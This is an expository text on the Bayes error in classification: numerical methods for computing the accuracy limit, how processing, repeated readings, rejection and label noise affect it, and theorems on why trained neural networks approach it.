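The most direct numerical method lays a regular grid over the space of measurements. It multiplies the height of the tallest scaled curve at each grid point by the size of one grid cell, then adds the results to approximate the accuracy limit. With two classes, using the lower curve instead approximates the Bayes error. For two Gaussians with d = 2 and a grid point at the cut, a spacing of 0.5 gives a Bayes error of 16.4% and a spacing of 0.1 gives 15.89%, compared with the exact value of 15.87%.

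Metzner and colleagues calculated the limit for two features on a grid running from −8 to 8 on each axis in steps of 0.01. They plotted the limit against the distance between two classes, from 0 to 5. For two round clouds whose centres are 1 apart, they report a limit of about 0.69, which agrees with Φ(0.5).

The two-feature grid has about 2.6 million points, which a computer can process in moments. With three features, the same spacing would require about 4 billion points, and with ten, about 10³². A coarser grid does not solve the problem, because the images in a common test set of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, each a feature, and even two points per axis would make 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, points.

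Nearly all of those points would also lie where the distribution has almost no probability. With two features, 99.9% of a round Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 lies in a circle that covers 17% of the square from −8 to 8. With ten features, the corresponding ball fills about 0.005% of the cube. Das and Geisler add that any finite grid cuts off part of the tails, and that a long, thin cloud needs a grid fitted to it by hand.

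The growth also occurs with discrete features. If each of n features can take m values, there are mⁿ combinations to add up. An exact answer is probably out of reach for large n, even when the features are independent within each class. Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava (2025), in *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians*, cite a proof that a fast exact method for this case could also be used to count the solutions of arbitrary logical formulas, a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast solution.

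An approximation takes much less computation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give an algorithm for the total variation distance (TV) between any two Gaussians, even with different covariances. It changes coordinates so that the features are independent within both classes, divides each axis into pieces, and processes the axes without listing every combination. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the number of features. For equally common classes, R* = ½(1 − TV), so the result also gives the accuracy limit. The algorithm guarantees a small percentage error in TV, which is enough for most purposes, but the percentage error in R* may be large when R* is close to zero.

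### Counting errors on random draws

Monte Carlo integration avoids the grid by drawing artificial cases from the known distributions. Each draw picks a class according to the priors and then picks an x from that class's density. The Bayes classifier assigns a class to x, and the share of wrong answers estimates R*. With n draws, the standard error of the estimate is

√(R*(1 − R*) / n)

Wheat and colleagues used 1,024,000 draws, in 1,000 batches of 1,024, to estimate the true Bayes error for their simulated problems. If the Bayes error is 15.9%, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.036 percentage points. Halving the standard error would take four times as many draws.

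The number of features does not appear in the formula, so adding features doesn't increase the number of draws needed, though each draw takes longer to produce and classify. A small sample gives an imprecise estimate with any number of features. In simulations by Wheat and colleagues with 20 features and 1,000 cases per class, the Bayes classifier's error rate was within about 2 points of the true value in 95% of runs.

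Because the densities are known, we can compute the exact posteriors at each draw x. The smaller posterior has mean R*, so averaging it over the draws estimates R* more efficiently than counting errors does. For two Gaussians with d = 2, this reduces the standard error for 1,024,000 draws from 0.036 to about 0.014 percentage points.

Very small errors are harder to estimate by counting, because few or none of the draws are misclassified. Das and Geisler tested this on two Gaussian classes with three features and the same covariance matrix, for which the Mahalanobis distance gives the exact Bayes error. With 100 million draws, the method failed at separations above about 10. At a separation of 12, the Bayes error is one in a billion, so 100 million draws would usually contain no errors.

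### Integrating Gaussians directly

Methods specific to Gaussian classes can handle both many features and small probabilities. If all K classes have the same covariance matrix, flat boundaries separate them, and a member of class k is classified correctly if it satisfies K − 1 linear inequalities, one for each other class. The limit is the average of the classes' probabilities of correct classification, weighted by their priors.

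Gessner, Kanjilal and Hennig (2019), in *Integrals over Gaussians under Linear Domain Constraints*, calculate such probabilities with a series of nested regions. They loosen the inequalities until about half of all random draws satisfy them. They then draw new points within that region, tighten the inequalities until about half of the new points remain, and repeat this until they reach the original region. Multiplying the fractions kept at each step gives the probability. A region with a probability of one in a million takes about 20 halvings, whereas simple counting would need many millions of draws to measure it well. The sampler that draws the new points moves along ellipses and can calculate exactly where an ellipse crosses the boundaries, so it never has to discard a point. Gessner and colleagues report that most earlier methods could handle at most a few tens of variables.

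Theisen and colleagues used this method to calculate Bayes errors and checked it on two classes with 784 features. They drew the two means at random at a distance of 1 from the origin and varied the standard deviation, which was the same for every feature. The results closely matched Φ(d/2). This is a weaker test than the number of features suggests, because the integral depends only on the K − 1 weighted sums in the inequalities. However many features there are, two classes need only one sum and ten classes need nine. The calculation ran efficiently for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 features, but needed a great deal of memory for images of 64 by 64.

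When the covariances are unequal, the inequalities contain squares, and Theisen and colleagues knew of no efficient method for this case. Das and Geisler provide one for two classes. They rescale the features so that one class becomes a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1. The logarithm of the ratio of the scaled densities is then a weighted sum of squared independent Gaussians, plus an ordinary Gaussian term. The share of that class on the wrong side of the boundary is the probability that this sum has the wrong sign, which can be computed with a one-dimensional integral for any number of features.

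With more than two classes, several curved boundaries can enclose a region. Das and Geisler handle this with a second method, in which they send out rays from the centre of a class, find where each ray enters and leaves the region, and add up the probability along the parts inside. They can cover the ray directions with a grid for up to four features, and they choose them at random for more. On several test problems with curved boundaries, both methods agreed with Monte Carlo to within about 0.1%. In the test with three features and equal covariances, both remained accurate up to a separation of about 75, where the Bayes error is close to the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic can store.

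## What raises or lowers the limit?

Transforming the measurements cannot raise the accuracy limit, but it can lower it by discarding information about the class. Adding new information can raise the limit. A classifier that is allowed to decline doubtful cases can exceed the limit on the cases it answers.

### Processing cannot raise the limit

Let T be any fixed calculation that turns the features x into new features z = T(x). It might round a number, remove noise from a photograph or pass x through several layers of a neural network. A classifier g that uses only z gives each case the class g(T(x)), which is a function of x. Its error rate is therefore at least the Bayes error for x. This holds for every g, including the Bayes classifier for z, so

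R*(z) ≥ R*(x)

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove for two classes that no calculation on x can lower the Bayes error. They compare this result with the data processing inequality, the information-theory theorem that no calculation on x can increase the information x carries about y. The result also covers calculations that add random noise, provided the noise is independent of the label once x is fixed, because random guessing does not help.

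If T is invertible, so that x can be recovered from z, the inequality applies in both directions and the two Bayes errors are equal. Taking the logarithm of a positive quantity or encrypting a file with a fixed key therefore does not change the limit, although the encrypted file may be much harder to learn from. Theisen and colleagues prove the same result for smooth maps by changing variables in the integral. At each point, the map stretches space by the same factor for every class, so the factor cancels. They use this result to calculate Bayes errors for normalizing flows, which are invertible neural networks that turn simple distributions into complicated ones.

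### When a lossy change keeps the limit

A lossy calculation gives the same z to several values of x, so a classifier that uses z must assign them all to the same class. The limit stays the same exactly when one class is a best choice for all of them, since by the formula for the excess error, a rule makes extra errors only where it picks a class with less than the highest posterior. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*, states that if no x has a tie for the highest posterior, z keeps the limit exactly when it still determines the Bayes classifier's choice.

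In the table of 1,000 cases, an instrument that reports only "low" or "not low" leaves the limit at 80%, because the Bayes classifier assigns middle and high readings to the same class. An instrument that reports only "high" or "not high" lowers the limit to 74%, because the classifier must then assign low and middle readings to the same class. The better choice for them is A, which adds 60 errors.

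Turgeman and Tirer's proof explains the loss another way, using the formula that calculates the Bayes error from the absolute differences between the classes. Merging two readings adds their differences before taking the absolute value. A leads by 350 cases in the low column and B leads by 60 in the middle one, so the merged column contributes 290 instead of 410. Merging the middle and high readings loses nothing because B leads in both.

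A calculation that leaves the accuracy limit unchanged may still discard information that matters for other purposes. Sevetlidis gives the example of two cases where class 1 has probability 0.51 and 0.99. A classifier can assign both to class 1, but a forecaster who has to state the probabilities must tell them apart. In the table, merging middle and high readings replaces posteriors of 0.60 and 0.88 for class B with a single value of 0.73.

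The merged reading can also be worse for classification when one kind of error is more serious than the other. Suppose B is "sick" and a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed patient. With all three readings, the best rule calls only the high readings sick, for a total loss of 320. With the middle and high readings merged, the lowest possible loss is 450. *Statistical reduction before the target is known* (2026) proves that a summary is safe for every choice of actions and losses only if it is sufficient. In classification, a summary is sufficient if, once it is known, the rest of the data has the same distribution in every class. The merged reading is not sufficient, because 80% of the members of A in the merged group have a middle reading, compared with 45% of the members of B.

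### The sign, sine and cosine experiment

Metzner and colleagues tested lossy calculations on two equally common classes with two features. Each class was a round Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −½ or +½ on the first feature and at 0 on the second, so the limit was 69.1%. They applied the same function to both features of every case, then trained a perceptron and two Bayesian models on the results. All three classifiers had about the same accuracy.

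| Function | Reported accuracy | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 69% | 69.1% |
| Sign | about 69% | 69.1% |
| Sine | about 69% | 68.7% |
| Cosine | about 50% | 50.0% |

The sign function replaces every negative number with −1 and every positive number with +1, which reduces the plane to four points. This doesn't change the limit, because the best boundary is at 0 on the first feature, so the Bayes classifier uses only the sign of that feature.

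The cosine of a number is the same as the cosine of its negative. The two classes are mirror images of each other around 0, so taking the cosine gives them identical distributions, and no classifier can do better than guessing. This depends on where the classes are. If their centres were at 0 and 1 instead, the limit would still be 69.1% before the cosine but about 60% after it.

Metzner and colleagues state that the sine also preserves the sign of the first feature. That is true only between −π and π. Just beyond π the sine is negative, so a case with a first feature of 3.5 ends up on the same side as cases from the other class. The best rule after the sine is still to go by the sign. For the class centred at +½, its accuracy is the probability that the first feature lies between 0 and π or between −2π and −π (the ranges further out hardly matter):

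Φ(π − ½) − Φ(−½) + Φ(−π − ½) = 0.9959 − 0.3085 + 0.0001 = 0.687

The other class gives the same figure by symmetry. The limit therefore falls by 0.4 percentage points, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

This loss is too small to see in an accuracy measured on 2,000 test points, which has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Separate test sets for the original and transformed data would each need about 100,000 points for the loss to be twice its standard error. The loss is small only because few cases lie beyond π. If the class centres were at −3 and +3, the sine would lower the limit from 99.9% to about 55.5%.

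### Why processing can still help a trained classifier

Engineers often clean up or compress data before training a classifier. This cannot raise the limit, but it can improve accuracy by reducing the excess error that a classifier trained on a finite sample usually has.

Turgeman and Tirer analysed a classifier that estimates the mean of each class from training data and assigns each new case to the class with the nearer mean. The classes were Gaussian, with independent features of equal spread. They reduced the number of features with a projection that preserved the full difference between the true class means, which left the limit unchanged. They showed that unlabelled data are enough to learn such a projection. When the two classes had the same number of training cases, the projection lowered the predicted error at every finite sample size.

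For example, with 2,000 features, a separation of 1.5 and 5,000 training cases per class, Turgeman and Tirer's formula gives an error rate of 26.0%. Reducing the features to 1,000 lowers the error rate to 24.5%. The Bayes error is 22.7% in both cases. The benefit disappears as the training sample grows, because the classifier approaches the Bayes error with or without the reduction.

They also tested a neural network on noisy versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Removing the noise before classification reduced the network's errors, and the relative gain was largest at intermediate training sizes. The denoiser had been trained on 15,000 clean, unlabelled photographs, so the whole system learned from more data than the classifier's training set alone.

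### Repeated readings

Adding a feature cannot lower the limit on accuracy, because a classifier can ignore it. How much the feature raises the limit depends on what information it adds about the class beyond the existing features.

The simplest case is repeating the same measurement. Suppose that each reading is Gaussian with the same standard deviation in both classes, that the classes are equally common and d apart, and that the errors in different readings are independent. The average of n readings has the same two class means as a single reading, but its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √n. The separation is therefore d√n, and

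accuracy limit = Φ(d√n / 2)

Averaging the readings discards information but does not change the limit on accuracy. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is the sum of d²/2 − dx over the readings x, so it depends on the readings only through their average.

| Readings n | Separation if d = 1 | Accuracy limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 84.1% |
| 9 | 3 | 93.3% |
| 16 | 4 | 97.7% |

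Reaching 99% takes 22 readings. More readings can bring the limit as close to 100% as desired, as long as the errors are independent.

They often are not. Repeating a blood test averages out the errors of the instrument, but it does not remove lasting differences between healthy people. If any two readings from the same class have a correlation of ρ, the separation is

d√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With d = 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between readings, 16 readings raise the accuracy limit only to 75.4%. No number of readings can raise it above 76.0%, so exceeding that requires a different measurement.

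### Declining to answer

Chow derived the best rule for a system that may decline a case. Suppose that a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0 and declining has a loss of c. Answering with the most probable class has an expected loss of one minus its posterior, so the best rule is to answer if the highest posterior is above 1 − c and to decline if it is below. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to c = 0.1, which makes one wrong answer as bad as ten declined cases. With two classes, the system should never decline if c is above ½, because even a coin toss has an expected loss of only ½.

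*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this rule does not require the exact posteriors. It only requires knowing whether the probability of class 1 is below c, above 1 − c or in between.

For two equally common Gaussian classes with d = 2, the posterior of one class reaches 0.9 at a distance of ln(9)/2, or about 1.10, from the midpoint between the means. A case from either class falls beyond that distance on the correct side with probability 46.1% and on the wrong side with probability 1.8%. A rule that answers only when one class has a posterior of at least 0.9 therefore answers 47.9% of cases, and its accuracy on them is 46.1/47.9, or 96.3%.

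| Posterior needed to answer | Cases answered | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 84.1% |
| 0.70 | 79.5% | 90.3% |
| 0.80 | 66.6% | 93.2% |
| 0.90 | 47.9% | 96.3% |
| 0.95 | 32.5% | 97.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.8% | 99.5% |

Accuracy on the answered cases is above the threshold because most of them have posteriors well above it. However, declining also gives up correct answers. At a threshold of 0.9, the best guess would have been right for 73% of the declined cases.

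Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the share of declined cases changes with the threshold. When the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the classifier answers an additional 18.7% of all cases. Each of these has a posterior between 0.8 and 0.9, so between 10% and 20% of the new answers must be wrong (the exact figure is 14.6%). Adding up many small steps like this gives the error rate at any threshold. Anyone who knows the true posteriors can therefore calculate the error rate from unlabelled cases.

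In practice, the penalty for declining a case may be hard to state. One alternative is to set a maximum error rate and answer as many cases as possible. Another is to fix the share of cases to answer and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the same kind of rule is best for all three problems. It uses the Bayes classifier and declines the cases where that classifier is most likely to be wrong. Sometimes the rule must choose at random among cases exactly at the threshold. To answer 85% of the cases in the table, for instance, it would answer all low and high readings and a random half of the middle ones, and it would be wrong on 16.5% of the answered cases.

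*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with a hypothetical one that accepts all of a classifier's correct answers before any of its wrong ones. In the Gaussian example, this system would be 100% accurate when answering 47.9% of cases. The best rule that uses only x reaches 96.3% on the same share of cases, and the 3.7-point gap is due entirely to class overlap. A trained classifier can lose more accuracy through a poor decision rule or a poor ranking of its answers. Rabanser and Papernot found that recalibration that only rescales the probabilities does little to fix the ranking, because the same cases stay at the top. It does affect a fixed threshold such as 0.9, since it changes how many cases pass.

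### Raising the Bayes error on purpose

Some people want to publish photographs without letting others train classifiers on them. One approach is to make small changes to the images so that a classifier trained on them works badly on unaltered images. Zhang, Sun and colleagues try to do this by raising the Bayes error of the training data (*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, 2025).

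Their method first estimates the posteriors at each image from the labels of similar images, using a neural network to measure similarity. It then repeatedly adjusts the images to raise the estimated Bayes error. No colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the changes are hard to see. On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 5.65% to 24.53%, which puts the estimated accuracy limit on the altered data at about 75.5%. Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers and tested them on clean images.

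| Training data | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| All images, unaltered | 95.12% |
| Half of the images, unaltered | 91.16% |
| Half unaltered, half altered | 69.68% |
| All images, altered | 28.12% |
| Altered images, with adversarial training | 74.5% |

Adversarial training, in the last row, is a countermeasure that trains the classifier on inputs with further small changes chosen to mislead it.

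The method clearly harmed the trained classifiers, but the 75.5% limit for the altered data does not explain an accuracy as low as 28.12%. Zhang and colleagues describe the Bayes error as an upper bound on the performance of anyone who trains on the data, but the theorem only limits accuracy on cases from the same distribution. The test images were unaltered, so they have their own limit. The result of 74.5% is close to 75.5%, but a better training method could exceed 75.5% on clean images without contradicting the theorem.

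Label noise can raise the Bayes error without changing the best rule. Suppose we flip each label in the table of 1,000 cases with probability 10%. The Bayes error measured against the flipped labels rises from 20% to 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%, or 26%. But the more common class at each reading stays the same, so the best rule does too, and it is still right for 80% of cases when scored against the true labels. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves more generally that if noise never changes which class is most probable at any x, a rule is optimal for the noisy labels exactly when it is optimal for the clean ones.

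The same can be true of a classifier that learns from the noisy labels. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) considers learning methods whose error against noisy labels approaches the noisy Bayes error as the sample grows. If every label has the same chance of being flipped, and that chance is below one half, their error against true labels approaches the clean Bayes error. The noise lowers the accuracy limit on the training data, but with a large enough sample these methods still come close to the best possible accuracy on clean data.

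A classifier can learn a useless rule even from training data with a low Bayes error. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method that adds a faint pattern to each image according to its label. The pattern makes the altered images easier to classify, but a classifier that relies on it fails on clean images. The processing inequality does not rule out the lower Bayes error, because the changes depend on the label as well as the image.

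The word "provably" in the title refers only to a proof that the adjustments do not lower the estimated Bayes error, which can differ from the true one. The estimate appears too high even for the unaltered images, since it implies an accuracy limit of 94.35% and the classifier trained on them scored 95.12%. The evidence that the method protects images is therefore the measured drop in accuracy, and a different training method might recover some of that accuracy.

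## Why should a trained perceptron approach the limit?

The usual training losses are lowest, on average over all cases, when a perceptron's outputs equal the true posteriors. A large enough perceptron with enough training cases and a good enough optimiser should therefore come close to the Bayes classifier. The original perceptron rule does not minimise such a loss, and it fails when classes overlap.

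### The single-layer perceptron

A single-layer perceptron for two classes multiplies each feature in a list x by a weight from a list w, adds the results to a constant b, and answers class 1 if the total, w·x + b, is positive. Its boundary is a straight line with two features, or a plane with three. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced a rule for learning the weights in the late 1950s. The rule goes through the training cases one at a time and changes nothing after a correct answer. After a wrong answer, it adds x to the weights and 1 to b if the label is class 1, and subtracts the same amounts if the label is class 2. If a straight boundary can separate the training classes perfectly, the rule finds one after a finite number of corrections.

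If the classes overlap, the weights never stop changing, because every boundary misclassifies some cases and the rule changes the weights after each misclassified case. In the table of 1,000 cases, even weights that match the Bayes classifier would change after one case in five.

The same table shows how much this can reduce accuracy. Suppose each reading has its own input, which is 1 for that reading and 0 otherwise, there is no b, and all weights start at 0. Each weight then depends only on the cases with its own reading. A member of A raises the weight from 0 to 1, a member of B lowers it from 1 to 0, and nothing else changes it. The perceptron therefore assigns each case the class of the latest case with the same reading. In the long run this amounts to probability matching, so its error rate is 28.6% instead of 20%. Some set of weights would make this perceptron match the Bayes classifier,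 but the rule does not keep the weights there.

A different training method solves this problem. Let the unit output a probability of class 1 instead of a yes or no:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training then minimises the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the unit gives to the correct class. At the minimum, the corrections from the two classes cancel, so the weights can settle even when the classes overlap.

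The formula for f makes the log-odds, ln[f/(1 − f)], equal to w·x + b. The unit can therefore match the true posterior only if the true log-odds are also linear in x. They are linear for two Gaussian classes with means μ_1 and μ_2 and the same covariance matrix Σ. By Bayes' formula, the log-odds are ln(π_1/π_2) plus the logarithm of the ratio of the densities, in which the squared terms cancel, as they do in the derivation of the Mahalanobis distance. This leaves w·x + b with

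w = Σ⁻¹(μ_1 − μ_2) and b = ln(π_1/π_2) − ½μ_1ᵀΣ⁻¹μ_1 + ½μ_2ᵀΣ⁻¹μ_2

For two equally common classes with means 0 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, w is −2 and b is 2. With enough training cases, the unit's weights approach these values and its accuracy approaches the limit of 84.1%.

The result is different if both means are 0 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. The log-odds are then ln 2 − 3x²/8, which is not linear in x. Because both classes are symmetric around 0, the logistic loss is lowest at w = 0 and b = 0, so the unit outputs ½ for every case and is right 50% of the time. The best single cut has an accuracy of 58.1%, and the limit is 66.1%. So logistic training may not even find the best straight boundary when the true log-odds are not linear. Adding x² as a second input fixes the problem here, because the log-odds are linear in x².

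### Why training recovers the posteriors

Engineers rarely know which extra inputs to add. A multilayer perceptron can construct them itself, in one or more layers of hidden units between the features and the output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to it. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

To see what training does to such a network, let its output f lie between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 for class 1 and 0 for class 2. Among all cases with the same x, a share η has y = 1. Their average squared error is

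η(1 − f)² + (1 − η)f² = (f − η)² + η(1 − η)

The second term does not depend on the network, and the first is zero only when f = η. The best possible output is therefore the true posterior. The average cross-entropy at x is −η ln f − (1 − η) ln(1 − f), and its slope with respect to f is

(f − η) / (f(1 − f))

The slope is negative when f is below η and positive when f is above it, so this loss is also lowest at f = η. With several classes and one output for each, the same argument applies to each output separately.

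Neither loss falls to zero at its minimum. Even a network that outputs the exact posteriors has an average squared error of E[η(1 − η)], and its cross-entropy also has a floor above zero. The table of 1,000 cases gives these values:

| Loss | Best output at each x | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | η | 0.143 |
| Cross-entropy | η | 0.451 |
| Hinge loss | +1 or −1 | 0.400 |
| Share of errors | Anything that gives the likelier class | 0.200 |

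The hinge loss applies to networks whose output g can be any number and that assign x to class 1 when g is positive. The loss is max(0, 1 − g) for members of class 1 and max(0, 1 + g) for members of class 2. If η is the probability of class 1 at x, the average loss there is 1 − (2η − 1)g for g between −1 and 1. This is lowest at g = +1 if class 1 is likelier and at g = −1 if class 2 is. The lowest possible expected loss over all x is twice the Bayes error. A network that reaches this minimum picks the likelier class at each x, but its output doesn't give the class probabilities.

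Hampshire and Pearlmutter (1990), in *Equivalence Proofs for Multi-Layer Perceptron Classifiers and the Bayesian Discriminant Function*, worked out which losses recover the posteriors. They considered losses L(u) that depend only on the distance u between the output and the target of 0 or 1. The average loss at x is flat where (1 − η)L′(f) = ηL′(1 − f), so the minimum is at f = η for every η only if

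L′(u) / L′(1 − u) = u / (1 − u)

Squared error and cross-entropy satisfy this condition, but the fourth power of the distance does not. If the true posterior η is 0.88, the output that minimises the fourth-power loss is 0.66. The output is still above ½ whenever η is, so a network that minimises this loss picks the more probable class.

The proof by Hampshire and Pearlmutter assumes a very large number of independent training cases and a network flexible enough to represent the posteriors. It also assumes that the space of measurements divides into a finite number of regions in which the densities are practically constant. This rules out, for example, two classes separated by a fractal boundary.

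### From probabilities to accuracy

With a finite training sample, f will differ somewhat from η. Ko and Huo (2024), in *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, review a standard bound on how much accuracy this costs. Suppose that a classifier answers class 1 when f(x) is at least ½. At an x where it disagrees with the Bayes classifier, f and η lie on opposite sides of ½. The distance from η to ½ is then no larger than the distance from η to f, so |2η − 1| ≤ 2|f − η|. Putting this into the formula for the excess error gives

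R(f) − R* = E[|2η − 1| · 1{disagreement}] ≤ 2E|f − η|

Good probability estimates therefore guarantee good accuracy. Suppose a network outputs a probability of 0.51 for class A at middle readings, where the true value is 0.40, and is exact elsewhere. The bound on the excess error is 2 × 0.30 × 0.11, or 6.6 percentage points, and the excess error is 6 points. If the output is 0.49 instead, the bound is still 5.4 points, but the excess error is zero.

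The training loss gives a weaker guarantee. If Δ is the amount by which a network's average cross-entropy on new cases exceeds its floor, Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, show that

Δ ≥ 2E[(f − η)²] ≥ ½(R(f) − R*)²

The excess error is therefore at most √(2Δ). In the example with an output of 0.51, Δ is about 0.0073, so the bound allows an excess error of up to 12 percentage points. The bound guarantees an excess error below 1 percentage point only if the cross-entropy is within 0.00005 of its minimum.

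The reverse does not hold, because a network with poor probabilities can still have optimal accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which side of ½ each output falls. In the example, the true posteriors for class A are 0.89, 0.40 and 0.12 at low, middle and high readings. A network that outputs 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01 is still right 80% of the time, which is the limit, but its cross-entropy is 0.93, about twice the floor. Ji and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained on logistic loss are often overconfident like this. Once a network classifies every training case correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by pushing its outputs towards 0 and 1.

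### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

The gap between a trained network's loss and the floor has three parts. Let L be the average loss on new cases and L* its floor. For a given architecture, let f_best be the network with the lowest L, f_fit the network with the lowest loss on the training sample, and f the network that training actually produces. Then

L(f) − L* = [L(f_best) − L*] + [L(f_fit) − L(f_best)] + [L(f) − L(f_fit)]

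The first bracket is the approximation error, which is zero if the architecture can represent the posteriors. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* that a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate practically any function as closely as desired, but they gave no bound on the number of units needed. A network of fixed size is a parametric model, and *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) points out that the error of a classifier based on such a model usually converges to a value above the Bayes error as the training data grows. The single unit that outputs ½ for every case is an extreme example.

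The estimation error arises because the sample differs from the population. It tends to be larger for more flexible networks and smaller with more training cases. The optimisation error arises because training may not find the lowest loss on the sample. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest, and can stop at a poor solution. This third bracket can also be negative, because f_fit may match noise in the sample that a less thoroughly trained network does not, so stopping training early can improve accuracy.

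A well-designed network, in the sense needed to approach the limit, has to meet several conditions:

- The training loss is lowest when the output indicates the likelier class.
- The network has enough hidden units to represent the posteriors closely, at least near the boundary, and gets more of them as the sample grows.
- The training cases are independent draws from the population on which the network will be used, and there are enough of them for a network of that flexibility.
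- The optimiser gets close to the lowest training loss, unless stopping earlier gives better results on new cases.
- Cases kept out of training determine the size of the network, the stopping time and any penalty on large weights.

If a larger network reaches a much lower loss on both training and new cases, the smaller one probably had a large approximation or optimisation error. A loss that is much higher on new cases than on training cases suggests estimation error.

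### Theorems about the best-fitting network

A learning method is consistent if its excess error goes to zero as the sample grows, and universally consistent if this happens for every distribution. Farago and Lugosi (1993), in *Strong universal consistency of neural network classifiers*, proved universal consistency for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which turn a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. The number of hidden units must grow with the number of training cases n, but more slowly than n/log n, and the weights must minimise the number of training errors. They also showed that when the posteriors belong to the Barron class of fairly regular functions, the excess error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), so 16 times as many cases halve the bound.

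The theorem does not describe practical training, because finding the weights with the fewest training errors takes too much computation. Ji and colleagues call this algorithm intractable.

Ko and Huo state a similar theorem for much larger ReLU networks, with at least n units in a layer or at least n layers. According to the theorem, the error of the network with the lowest logistic loss on the training sample converges to the Bayes error for every distribution of bounded features. They call this network computationally feasible because the loss is convex, which means that every local minimum is a global one. But the loss is convex in the network's output, not in its weights, and Ko and Huo acknowledge in the conference version that they do not consider how to find the minimum.

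The proof also has a gap. It shows that the chosen network makes no training errors. It then relies on the claim that, in a large sample, any network whose true error is well above R* makes more training errors than a nearly optimal one. But a network with enough hidden units can match every training label and be wrong almost everywhere else, so this claim fails whenever R* is above zero. Mücke and Steinwart (2019), in *Global Minima of DNNs*, had already constructed such networks. The theorem might hold under further conditions, but making no training errors is not enough, contrary to what Ko and Huo suggest in a remark.

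### How fast the error can fall

We can't tell from consistency alone how large a sample a method needs. Devroye and colleagues prove in their textbook that no learning method approaches the Bayes error at a guaranteed rate for all distributions. Given any sequence of numbers that starts at 1/16 or below and shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is for every learning method a distribution with a Bayes error of zero on which the method's expected error is at least the nth term for every sample size n.

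A simpler argument shows why a fixed sample size cannot be enough. Suppose that x takes one of a million equally likely values, and that a separate coin toss permanently sets the class of each value. The Bayes error is zero, because each value always has the same class. After 10,000 training cases, there is a 99% chance that a new case has a value not in the sample, and any method can only guess its class. The expected error is therefore at least 49.5% when averaged over all outcomes of the coin tosses, so it is at least that high for some outcomes. This doesn't contradict universal consistency, which concerns what happens as the sample grows while the distribution stays fixed. With many millions of cases, the sample would contain almost every value.

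Guaranteed rates therefore need assumptions about the distribution. One is the Tsybakov noise condition, which limits how many cases have posteriors close to one half:

P(|2η(x) − 1| ≤ t) ≤ αt^s for all small t

A larger s means fewer doubtful cases. With s = 0, every distribution satisfies the condition. Two equally common Gaussians with d = 2 satisfy it with s = 1, because η crosses ½ with a nonzero slope. The value of s is infinite if no posterior lies within some fixed distance of ½, as in the table of 1,000 cases. *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Networks in a Classification Setting* (Meyer, 2022) uses a closely related condition, which requires that any classifier that disagrees with the Bayes classifier on many cases loses a certain amount of accuracy.

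The other common assumption is that the posterior has a simple structure. Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, assume that a chain of simpler functions produces it. Each component of these functions either takes the largest of several inputs or varies smoothly with at most d* inputs, even if x has many more features. If β measures the smoothness and is at least 1, the best guaranteed excess error shrinks roughly like n^(−r), where

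r = β(s + 1) / (d* + (s + 2)β)

They prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate over all these distributions, and that a ReLU network of suitable size that minimises the hinge loss achieves it up to a logarithmic factor. With β = 2 and d* = 4, the formula gives:

| Noise exponent s | Rate r | Increase in n needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 16 times |
| 1 | 0.40 | 5.7 times |
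| 3 | 0.57 | 3.4 times |
| Infinite | 1 | 2 times |

The posterior's structure matters even more than the noise. If the posterior depended jointly on all 784 pixels of an image, with β = 2 and s = 1, halving the bound would take about 10⁵⁹ times as many cases. The theorem explains how networks could learn from high-dimensional data if real posteriors have the structure it assumes, but it does not show that they do.

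Zhang, Shi and Zhou write that networks trained on logistic loss may converge more slowly. The noise condition does not generally speed up convergence for this loss, probably because the loss also depends on how accurate the probabilities are far from the boundary. Their theorem applies to the network with the lowest training loss, not the one that gradient descent finds. Meyer proves optimal rates for networks that minimise the number of training errors, but says that computing these networks is usually not feasible.

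### Theorems about gradient descent

Ji and colleagues study a setting closer to practice, in which ReLU networks with a finite hidden layer start from random weights and learn by ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss. Only the weights between the features and the hidden units change. If training stops early enough and the width grows with the sample size, the error converges to the Bayes error for every distribution with bounded features. The output probabilities also converge to the true posteriors.

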